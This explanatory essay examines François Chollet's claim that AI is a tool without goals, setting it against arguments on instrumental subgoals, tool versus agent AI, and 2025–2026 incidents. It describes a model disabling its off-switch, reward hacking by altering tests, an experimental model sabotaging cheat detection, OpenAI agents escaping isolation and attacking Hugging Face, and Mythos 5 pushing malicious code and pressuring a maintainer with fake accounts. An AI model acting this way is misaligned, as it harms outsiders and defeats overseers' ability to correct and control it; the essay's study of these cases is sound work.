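# François Chollet's view that AI is a tool without goals and that the danger is misuse

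## What Chollet has said about AI, goals and danger

François Chollet is a French AI researcher and software engineer. In 2015 he created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks, and he worked at Google for nine years. On his website, he now describes himself as a co-founder of the company Ndea and of the ARC Prize, a contest that uses ARC-AGI, his series of tests of whether a system can handle problems it wasn't prepared for. He holds that AI automates thinking without producing a mind that wants anything. He therefore thinks people should worry about how other people use AI, and much less about machines turning against their makers.

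This debate centres on large language models (LLMs). To make one, developers have a program repeatedly predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished model can answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Chollet describes such models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset", in a February 2024 post that the programmer Simon Willison preserved on his blog. He has in mind something like a line through points on a graph. Where the points are close together, the line gives good answers for the gaps between them, which mathematicians call interpolation. Far from any point, it may give nonsense.

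Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a language model write ten thousand personalised scam emails. Rogue AI is an AI system that causes harm by pursuing something its developers and users did not intend. For example, a system told to keep a server running might lock out the technicians who come to switch the server off. A "goal" in this sense is an outcome that guides a system's choices, whether or not the system feels any desire for it.

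### The essay on cognitive automation

In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, Chollet argues that fiction has taught people to picture AI as an artificial mind that may choose its own goals and turn against humans. He calls this the Frankenstein archetype and thinks it has no connection with the technology that engineers build. He instead distinguishes three kinds of AI.

Cognitive automation means encoding human skills and concepts in software so that it can do tasks people normally do. Programmers can write the rules by hand, as in older symbolic AI, or fit a curve to many labelled examples, as in deep learning. Chollet writes that nearly all current AI is cognitive automation. Cognitive assistance means using AI to help a person understand the world and make better decisions. His example is Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions. On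 its own it automates picture-making, but it becomes assistance when a company builds it into a design tool that supports and extends a designer's work. He believes that AI's real potential lies in cognitive assistance.

Cognitive autonomy would mean artificial minds that set their own goals, adapt to circumstances their creators never foresaw and exist for their own sake. They might also have emotions or consciousness. Chollet considers all this science fiction "for the foreseeable future".

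Chollet points out that assistance and automation use the same technology and differ only in what people do with it. So the scheme's one real technical boundary is around autonomy, and the essay's best-known comparison is about that boundary. He writes that intelligence is to automation as a new form of life is to a cartoon character. An animator can draw each frame by hand or record an actor's movements, and a programmer can likewise write each rule or have deep learning extract the patterns from data. Either way, the result is a character that performs the scenes somebody planned.

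Chollet asks what difference remains if the cartoon is realistic enough and covers enough scenes. His answer is the ability to adapt to the unknown. Automation can at best handle "known unknowns over known tasks". For example, the engineers of a driverless car know that pedestrians step into the road, but not when the next one will. Intelligence can handle unforeseen kinds of events in unforeseen tasks.

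Driverless cars are also his main evidence. By his estimate, the industry had spent about $100 billion over ten years, roughly half the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme. Its cars could handle a controlled subset of driving situations in San Francisco and Phoenix, and they depended on millions of lines of human-written code as well as more data and bigger models. This is decent evidence that preparing a machine for everything is slow and expensive, but it has little to do with goals, because a car that adapted effortlessly to London on its first morning might still have no aim beyond reaching the passenger's address.

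Chollet ends by predicting that existing systems will still look like automation, however advanced they become: "Better cognitive cartoons, but still not alive." He sees no more reason to expect current technology to develop a will of its own and take over the world than to expect better clocks to lead to a time machine.

The clock comparison works only if automation and intelligence differ in kind, and Chollet has not always distinguished them so sharply. On 11 June 2024, in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that these abilities lie on a spectrum, with language models covering the earliest part. "I think so," Chollet replied, but he denied that scale alone would take them to the far end. A fitted curve, he said, can only generalise locally, to cases near its training data. To go further, researchers would need to combine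 it with program search, in which a computer tries out many small programs until one fits the examples. On this account, the forecast applies to only one way of building AI.

Chollet wrote the essay in about 2022, judging by its contents. He mentions Stable Diffusion, which came out in August of that year, and describes Cruise's driverless taxis as still in private testing in San Francisco. He also discusses language models without mentioning ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November. His statement that "today AI has no autonomy" therefore refers to the AI of that time.

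### The record by date

Chollet held both parts of this position before large language models appeared. In "The Singularity Is Not Coming" (August 2012), he argued that scientific progress had stayed linear even though the resources spent on it grew exponentially. In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (November 2017), he argued against the idea that a self-improving machine would rapidly outpace human ability. He was also worried about how AI would be used. In July 2016 he wrote that nothing guarantees a technological revolution will turn out well for humanity, and in March 2018 he published "What Worries Me About AI", about companies that use AI to manipulate their users.

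Chollet made his clearest dated remarks on policy in a post of 13 November 2023, which Willison also preserved. He wrote that two things in AI may need regulation: the reckless deployment of certain potentially harmful applications, "same as any software really", and monopolistic behaviour by some providers of language models. He thought the technology itself needs regulation no more than databases or transistors do, and he called limits on the size of models, or on the computing power behind them, pointless. The danger he sees is human conduct, careless as well as malicious, which is broader than misuse. A firm that harms people by rushing a faulty medical chatbot to market, for example, is at fault even if it didn't mean to harm anyone.

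His best-known remarks about AI "doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, also come from X. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, published while he still worked at Google, reports that Chollet sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to bring abundance by then. He called both camps, the doomers and the "singularitarians", eschatological cults, movements built around a belief in the end of the world as we know it, and said that they drive normal people to crazy beliefs and behaviour. He did not think a takeover by Skynet, the machine network in the *Terminator* films, was something to worry about.

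Chollet's complaint applies equally to optimists and pessimists, and it concerns a real problem, since people in an online group that campaigns for a pause in AI development had described months of grief and trouble sleeping. But the doomers' beliefs could be true even if they make people miserable. His remarks address whether the doomers are right only in his further point, as The Decoder reports it, that today's AI lacks intelligence and generality.

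In mid-2024 Chollet gave several interviews and talks, nearly all of them about what intelligence is. In his conversation with Patel, he compared intelligence to a route-finding program, which needs somebody to give it a destination, but he made no argument about rogue AI or misuse. He also gave his most concrete account of why language models fall short. He said they could decode a Caesar cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, when the number was three or five, because examples with those numbers are common online. They failed when the number was nine, though a system that had learned the rule could decode the cipher with any number.

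He made the same case more briefly on X. Toby, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes posts in which Chollet describes modern AI's strategy as preparing for everything "so you never need intelligence", and calls it a terrible strategy because the world keeps changing. According to the description of *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence*, the 24 June 2024 episode of Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, he argues that language models will never be intelligent in the usual sense, although other approaches to AI might get there. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reports that he argued in his August keynote at the AGI-24 conference in Seattle that the models' apparent progress in some of their weak areas came from superficial, brittle fixes. He defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as a system that can pick up new skills efficiently and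 solve open-ended problems.

Chollet's plainest statement about danger dates from 6 November 2024 and comes second-hand, from the description of MLST's *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The show's makers report that Chollet does not share the apocalyptic concerns of some AI researchers. In their summary, he argues that intelligence itself is not dangerous, because it is just a tool for turning information into useful models, and that what matters is how people choose to use it. This fits what he had told Patel five months earlier.

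### Two arguments, often run together

Chollet has given two reasons for not fearing a machine takeover. One is that today's AI systems are not autonomous, because autonomy requires the ability to adapt to situations that nobody planned for, and they lack it. This is the argument of the 2022 essay, and the remark about Skynet also relies on it.

The other argument is about the nature of intelligence. Being able to turn information into models, or find routes to a destination, does not give a system a goal of its own. Somebody has to supply one. This is the tool argument from the November 2024 podcast, and if it is sound, it applies however intelligent the machine is.

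The argument from present limits holds only while those limits last. Chollet told Patel that he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version of ARC-AGI. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". In January 2025 he added that a system which passes the test has "non-zero fluid intelligence" (fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). He also wrote that passing reveals little about how intelligent the system is, and that he did not think o3 was AGI. Still, the claim in 2022 had been "no ability to adapt", and he now accepted that there was some.

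A missing ingredient also gives little comfort about the future. If the field lacks one good idea, as toby observes of Chollet's view, that idea could turn up tomorrow, and there may already be more than enough computing power to exploit it. Progress would be easier to predict if scaling were the only way to reach general intelligence, because people could at least guess the pace from spending and data.

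A further gap in Chollet's argument is that a lack of intelligence does not show that a system does only what some person wants, though it may limit how much harm the system can do. One of his own examples illustrates this. He told Patel that many insects have no intelligence at all and get through life perfectly well on fixed programs that evolved in their nervous systems. A wasp is therefore not intelligent by his standard, and it would not count as autonomous in the essay's sense either. It still builds a nest and stings people who come too near, without anyone having instructed it to.

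If AI becomes properly adaptive, the argument from present limits will no longer hold. Such an AI might still not be autonomous, but the tool argument would be the only remaining reason to think so.

The essay is harder to reconcile with Chollet's later remarks than it needs to be, because it treats the power to adapt and the power to set one's own goals together as autonomy, and it likens intelligence to a new form of life. Living things have their own goals, so a reader who took the comparison literally would conclude that real machine intelligence is exactly what we should fear. Reconciling the essay with the later remarks requires separating the two powers and accepting that engineers could build a machine that adapts to anything but doesn't set its own goals. That position is coherent, and Chollet's current work requires it. He gives "algorithms capable of autonomous abstraction (i.e.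 general intelligence)" as his first research interest, which means he is trying to build the very ability whose absence made the AI of 2022 seem safe.

### The premises

Chollet's statements can be read as three connected claims, though he has not set them out that way. The first rules out only intelligence itself as a source of machine goals. Goals might still come from elsewhere, such as how developers train a system or the software they put around it, so the third claim follows only if the second is also true.

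1. Intelligence brings no goals. A system can get better at reaching outcomes without coming to have outcomes of its own.
2. AI is not becoming autonomous. Current systems are automation, and more of the same will produce better automation, not minds that set their own aims.
3. The serious danger therefore lies in human use, in what people do with AI on purpose or through recklessness.

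## Intelligence as a means to a given goal

Chollet claims that a system can get better at achieving goals without developing goals of its own. His opponents dispute this less than his other two claims. In June 2024 he illustrated it for Patel by comparing intelligence to the route-finding code in a strategy video game.

In such a game, "fog of war" hides areas the player has never seen and any changes to areas since the player's last visit. Chollet asked Patel to imagine a map of future situations and the connections between them instead of a map of places. He said intelligence is a pathfinding algorithm that finds the best route on that map "once you set a goal". Someone who wants to become a doctor can use it to work out that the chemistry exam comes before medical school, but not to decide whether medicine is worth pursuing. Chollet added that if the map were complete and never changed,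 nobody would need intelligence, because a machine could memorise every route.

His formal definition doesn't include drives either. "On the Measure of Intelligence", his 2019 paper that introduced ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Roughly, a system scores higher if it reaches more skill on unfamiliar tasks with less built-in knowledge and practice. If one person plays decent chess after 20 games and another after 2,000, the quicker learner is more intelligent by this measure, at least at chess. Whether either of them cares about chess makes no difference. The formula does weight tasks by importance, but whoever does the measuring chooses the weights.

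*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, likewise interprets Chollet's definition as not depending on whether a system sets its own goals. It also points out that the definition does not settle whether general intelligence requires more than doing well at tasks set by others.

Chollet's latest benchmark fits the route-finding comparison less well. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which credits him as benchmark designer, describes small turn-based games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions, not even about what counts as winning. The paper defines intelligence as efficiency in exploring, modelling the environment, planning and goal-setting, which it calls "a cornerstone of autonomy". Players must decide what to aim for, using clues in the game and their "own intrinsic drive".

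Taken literally, this makes having goals part of being intelligent, which contradicts Chollet's claim. But the games don't require players to set their own goals. Each level ends when the player meets a condition that a human designer wrote in advance, so a successful player has worked out someone else's goal, much as a new employee works out what the boss wants.

That is still more than a satnav does. If a machine can work out a goal from clues, a person doesn't have to spell it out, but the machine may get it wrong.

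### Common ground with his opponents

Some of the people who most fear advanced AI also separate intelligence from goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with some caveats, a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. For example, a brilliant planner could aim to cure malaria or to count blades of grass. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, along which possible minds can vary freely.

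In MLST's summary, Chollet concludes from the separation of intelligence and goals that intelligence is not dangerous in itself. But if intelligence brings no goals, it brings no good ones either, so nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to notice that its goal is foolish and drop it. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, not about what goals, if any, the systems that companies train will have.

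Some people reject the separation of intelligence from goals. The Next Web (2021) quotes the view that a truly intelligent AI "must have its own goals" and solve problems for its own sake. This is partly a dispute about the word "intelligent", since a machine that didn't meet this definition could still be extremely capable. The same article describes present AI as an extension of human intelligence, much as brains are agents of our genes. That comparison could undermine the view of AI as a tool, because brains evolved by helping to spread genes, but people now act against that function when they use contraception.

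The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, speaking on the podcast Clearer Thinking, described intelligence as the ability to make models, usually in the service of control, and thought Chollet's definition was closely related to his own. Bach uses "controller" to mean a system with a preference about how something should be in the future, such as a thermostat set to 20 degrees. He said a controller that can also model the future becomes an agent, because it can work out that its actions lead to different futures, some of which fit its preference better. He therefore agrees with Chollet that modelling and preferring are separate, but on his account it takes very little to combine them.

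### Subgoals that nobody chose

A machine that has no drives and pursues a goal a person chose may still acquire aims that nobody gave it. These are instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues only because they help it reach a further goal.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). His example was a robot built only to play chess. Without special precautions, he argued, it would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while it was off. It would also try to get more resources, because extra computing power would help it win more games. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom made the point more general, arguing that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying in existence, acquiring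 resources and keeping the final goal unchanged.

Chollet's own comparison with a satnav helps to explain why. A satnav searches a map of roads, which doesn't include its off switch. A map of all future situations would include those in which somebody has switched the machine off, from which few routes lead to the destination. It would also include those in which the machine has more money or computing power, from which many routes do. A good enough route-finder would therefore avoid being switched off and seek money and computing power, without caring about any of them.

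Suppose a task has 10 steps, and at each step there is a 5% chance that somebody stops the machine. The machine finishes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Now suppose it first spends an extra step, with the same 5% risk, on disabling the stop. If it gets through that step, nothing can interrupt it, so its overall chance of finishing is 0.95. A machine that ranks plans only by their chance of success will disable the stop.

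Its designers could subtract a penalty for trying to disable the stop. If the finished task is worth 1, disabling the stop adds about 0.35 to the expected value, so only a penalty above about 0.35 would make the machine leave the stop alone. Longer tasks need larger penalties. For a task of two steps, anything above 0.05 is enough, and for 100 steps the penalty has to be above about 0.94, because the machine would almost never finish with the stop in place. A penalty that worked in short tests could therefore fail on a long job. But if the chance of a stop is only one in a thousand per step, a penalty of 0.01 is enough for the ten-step task.

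The example assumes that the machine has one fixed goal, plans many steps ahead, can prevent itself from being stopped, and has no built-in deference to the person who might stop it. A chatbot that answers one question and halts has no later steps that being stopped would interrupt.

Deference can reverse the result without any penalty. Suppose people stop the machine only when a job has turned out not to be worth finishing, and its goal is to finish worthwhile jobs. Disabling the stop then lets it finish more jobs, but no more worthwhile ones. With the stop disabled, it finishes a worthwhile job with probability 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, slightly worse than if it leaves the stop alone. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) showed more generally in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine has reason to keep its off switch working if it is unsure what a person wants and treats the person's decision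 to use the switch as evidence, provided the person decides reasonably well.

An ordinary chess program pursues checkmate without trying to preserve itself or acquire resources, because it plans only over moves on the board. Omohundro's robot could develop those secondary goals because it can also plan actions in the room around it. So a common short version of the argument, that any system pursuing a primary goal will develop such secondary ones, is too strong. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, gave this version to the podcast network TWiT.

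The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects to the word "goal", arguing that people use it for two very different things. The goals of evolved creatures are sets of drives that hold in every context, that the creature can't bargain away, and that belong to a coherent sense of self. In his view, almost all scenarios of AI domination assume that AI systems will have unified goals or drives like ours, which makes it easy to assume that they might also be selfish and aggressive.

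Boudry is right to question the single unified goal, which the worked example also assumes. But the machine in the example isn't selfish. If handing the job to another machine gave a 0.96 chance of success, it would do so and let somebody switch it off.

### A bad specification or a will

A defender of Chollet can reply that people made every important choice in the example. They picked the goal, gave the machine access to its own stop mechanism and set the penalty too low. When a crane topples because an engineer got the load limit wrong, nobody concludes that the crane had a goal of its own. The machine's specification was wrong in the same way, and Chollet's view already covers such mistakes, since he counts reckless deployment among the things that may need regulation.

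This view seems right about who is to blame. It means the developers are responsible and can't excuse themselves by saying that the machine decided. It also directs engineers towards things they can change, such as the objective and what the machine has access to. But the danger to a person trying to switch the machine off is the same as if it had a will of its own, and the machine still counts as rogue AI.

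The crane comparison is also incomplete because a crane with the wrong load limit doesn't obstruct the engineer who comes to correct it. In the worked example, the mistaken objective gives the machine a reason to disable the means of correction. Similarly, Bostrom's list includes keeping the final goal unchanged because a machine that lets people rewrite its goal is less likely to achieve its current one. Calling the problem bad specification therefore changes who should be held responsible, but it reduces the danger only if developers can find their mistakes before a system can obstruct the repair.

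### Two designs for intelligence without agency

If a given goal is enough to produce unwanted subgoals, one response is to build intelligent systems that don't pursue goals. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a version of this in "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012). He criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines, for neglecting what he called tool AI. His main example was also a route-finder, Google Maps.

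In Karnofsky's account, an agent calculates which action would do best by some measure and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the alternatives and the likely consequences. For example, a driver who dislikes the route suggested by navigation software can take another one, and the software does nothing to prevent it.

In the worked example, a tool AI could not act on its own plan. The machine may still print a plan whose first step is to disable the stop, but a person would have to carry out that step. The protection therefore depends on how well the person understands the plan. People usually understand driving directions well enough, because they know what a shorter journey is and can see the road. With a plan of several thousand steps for designing a new drug, the user may not see which step is dangerous, and the software would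 need a model of what people care about to point it out. The separation between planning and acting is also easy to undo, since a short program that carries out each recommendation turns the tool into an agent, and companies have commercial reasons to write one.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, and colleagues (2025) proposed a more thorough separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe agency as combining intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act on the world. Their "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities, without choosing answers for the effects they might have. If a researcher asked whether a new drug damages the liver, the system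 would weigh all the theories that fit the evidence and report high uncertainty if they disagreed.

Karnofsky's tool still searches for the action that scores best and leaves only the last step to a person. Scientist AI is meant to estimate what is true, without searching for actions. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a guardrail on AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. Scientist AI could be turned into an agent too, if someone kept asking it which action is most likely to bring about a result and had a program carry out each answer.

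Bengio agrees with Chollet that intelligence can exist without goals, but they disagree about whether AI systems lack goals by default. Chollet's route-finder has no destination until somebody enters one. Bengio and colleagues argue that common training methods, which teach a system to imitate people or to please them, can produce goals that nobody chose, so developers who want a system without goals have to design it that way. Companies use both methods to train today's language models.

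## How goals and autonomy are added to AI systems

Chollet's second premise is that current AI is automation, and that more work of the same kind will only produce better automation. This described the products available in 2022 well. Since then, companies have added software that lets the text predictor act repeatedly and training that rewards it for finishing tasks. Neither addition closely resembles the artificial minds in his essay, but together they supply much of what he said was missing.

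### From predicting text to acting

A bare language model takes in text, produces more text and stops. Engineers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software, called scaffolding or a harness. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a harness controls the model's context and memory, gives it tools, organises its planning and determines how often it is called.

Suppose a programmer wants to fix an online shop that charges some customers twice. The scaffolding sends the model this request and a list of commands it can use. The model writes a command that opens the payment file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The most likely continuation is now an edit to the faulty line, so the model writes one. The scaffolding then runs the shop's tests and returns the results. This repeats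 until the budget runs out or the model writes that the job is done. On long jobs the text grows too long for the model to process, so the scaffolding has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary.

Each turn of the loop is still text prediction, but the system as a whole acts, observes the result and adjusts over many steps to reach an outcome. "Agency" here means the capacity to do this.

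A model that has only learned to predict text tends to be bad at this. It loses track of the task, or tries the same failed command five times. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. Suppose the model attempts the payment repair 16 times and the tests pass on four attempts. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25. A common version of RL adjusts the model in proportion to how far each attempt scored above or below that average. It makes every step of the four successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every step of the other twelve less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

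The score depends only on the result, not on how the model reached it. If one of the four successful attempts passed because the model had altered the tests, training reinforces its steps by the same 0.75. Researchers call this reward hacking. If one of the twelve failed attempts ended with an honest message that the model couldn't find the fault, training makes that message less likely. The user still sets the goal, but training makes the model more persistent and possibly more inclined to take shortcuts that no user asked for.

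Chollet's own foundation expects agency to move from the scaffolding, where people can see it and switch it off, into the model itself. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas in harness design will be built into models, as happened with chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the paper, chain-of-thought started as outside researchers' software around GPT-3, and OpenAI then developed the idea internally and sold the result as a model, o1.

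### Why companies build agents

In 2012, Karnofsky hoped that developers would keep AI as a tool that makes recommendations and leaves people to act. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools in the market and be more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument is that having a person approve each action slows the system down. If that person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The person's share of the time also grows as the machine improves. If an hour of machine work is followed by an hour of checking, checking takes half the total time, but if the machine becomes ten times faster, checking takes 60 of the 66 minutes. Gwern adds that people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to judge them,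 so they may cause more errors than they catch.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system that can act can also choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and when to look something up, while a pure tool has to take whatever its designers fixed in advance. He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always behave like a tool by doing nothing except answering. This assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof is also only about performance, and an agent that performs better may still be more dangerous than the tool.

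The history of language models supports him only in part. Most of what they know comes from predicting a fixed body of text, which is about as tool-like as training gets, and it's reasonable to think that most of their ability comes from this too. But developers then built agents on top of these models, for the commercial reasons he gave. *ARC-AGI-3* itself says that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have had considerable success in the market, and predicts that agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy.

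A stronger objection to Chollet's view comes from *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that engineers can't make an AI docile just by wanting it to be, because AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. However, one episode can't establish a general tendency, and some results from 2026 are evidence against this one.

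### Chollet's own test

In 2022, Chollet put adaptation to the unforeseen at the centre of autonomy. In 2024 he told Patel that many clear cases of such adaptation would change his mind about language models, and after o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test, he granted that there was some adaptation. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his explanation. GPT-4.5, though far larger than its predecessors, reached only about 10% on that test, while people score above 95% and a specialised version of o3 matched them. Chollet attributed o3's result to "test-time adaptation", methods that let a system change its own state while it works on a problem. This supports part of Gwern's argument, since o3 could spend more computation on a problem and try different lines of reasoning.

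Chollet had called cognitive autonomy science fiction for "the foreseeable future", but he has since forecast general AI for around 2030. Although general AI in his sense needn't include self-chosen goals, it is one of the main ingredients of cognitive autonomy.

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-3 to test agency, so players have to work out the aim of each game by trying things. In one game, the screen shows coloured tiles, some with small patterns on them. The player has to discover that each pattern specifies which neighbouring tiles should match a reference colour and which should differ from it. A person might click a tile, see it change colour, guess the rule from the arrangement that ends the level, and try that guess on the next, harder level.

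To score each completed level, the scorers divide a human baseline by the system's number of moves and square the result, so a system that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the others scored between 0.1% and 0.4%. At least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all of it.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka" (November 2026). A system that finished every level with an eighth more moves than the human baseline would score 79%.

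The standard scores are better evidence about the models. In the foundation's early trials, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another, which suggests that some of the intelligence came from the harness's designers. Training may also account for part of the rise. The foundation suspects that developers' models had absorbed the earlier ARC-AGI tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code without being shown it. Companies could also have trained on thousands of similar games since March, but the scored games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them unlike the public ones. It seems fair to discount the scores somewhat, but "no ability to adapt" is no longer a tenable description of the models.

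"Autonomy" covers several abilities, and how much this weakens the second premise depends on which one is meant. A delivery robot that finds a way round a flooded street nobody warned it about is adapting. If it keeps heading for the address on the parcel despite repeated obstacles, it is pursuing a given goal. If rain has washed the label off and the robot works out the destination from the shop's records, it is inferring a goal. It would be choosing its own goal only if it gave up deliveries for something that neither its instructions nor its training had directed it towards.

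A high score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a system can adapt, make inferences and pursue a goal. It doesn't show that the system chooses its own goals, since the designers fixed the win conditions and the standard prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The essay's claim that AI has no autonomy therefore no longer holds for adapting, but the score doesn't refute the part about minds that exist for their own sake. Most worries about rogue AI concern a system that adapts well and pursues the wrong goal, which doesn't require a mind of that kind.

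### Aims that nobody assigned

Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating can also teach a model other bad behaviour. In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let an experimental model learn to cheat on programming tasks used in the company's real training. They did not train it to misbehave in any other way, but once it cheated regularly, it also began to feign good values and cooperate with imaginary attackers, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it kept cheating, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers had given the model information about the cheats and chosen tasks that allowed them, so the study shows that misbehaviour can spread this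 way but gives little evidence of how often it does in ordinary training.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which were not experiments on misbehaviour, got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by the evaluation group METR that about 700 agents took part over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

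OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". The company had told each agent to find a hidden answer by exploiting a software flaw. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer through a shortcut. But some had read online that the test's grader also checks how an agent found the answer, and they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. This gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check.

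The agents tried to infer the real condition for success, much as a player does in ARC-AGI-3, but they got it wrong. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced them. It thinks this may have contributed to the attack.

Some agents went further: they stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Acquiring such resources is a textbook instrumental subgoal. One agent wrote that it should not harm an outside company's systems and paused, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others read the messages and refused to take part.

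In another incident that month, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). AISI reports no real-world harm. The model's task was to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. It went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

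Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack could have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16 pieces included. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

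The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a trap set by the test's designers, though plenty of human programmers use them. The clearly invalid arguments all favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they say the motive is hard to analyse. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a task continue, whether or not the reasoning is true, but they had no access to the details of the training.

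Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%, but it usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its figure is hard to interpret. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none, so greater capability doesn't have to bring more of this behaviour, contrary to the critics' general rule. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that.

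### Did anything go rogue?

Several writers object to calling AI agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. The word does suggest that the agents disobeyed orders, when they were mostly trying much too hard to pass tests that people had set them. On this reading, the incidents fit Chollet's view fairly well, because people had specified the automation badly and contained it poorly.

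Good evidence supports the part about containment. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT. It also estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August, after it had investigated the attack, would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

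Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory, because it imagines a general intelligence that can't see when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. People can step back from a plan that is going wrong and ask whether it still makes sense. Language models, in their view, only extend a plot already under way. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality, which they still consider dangerous.

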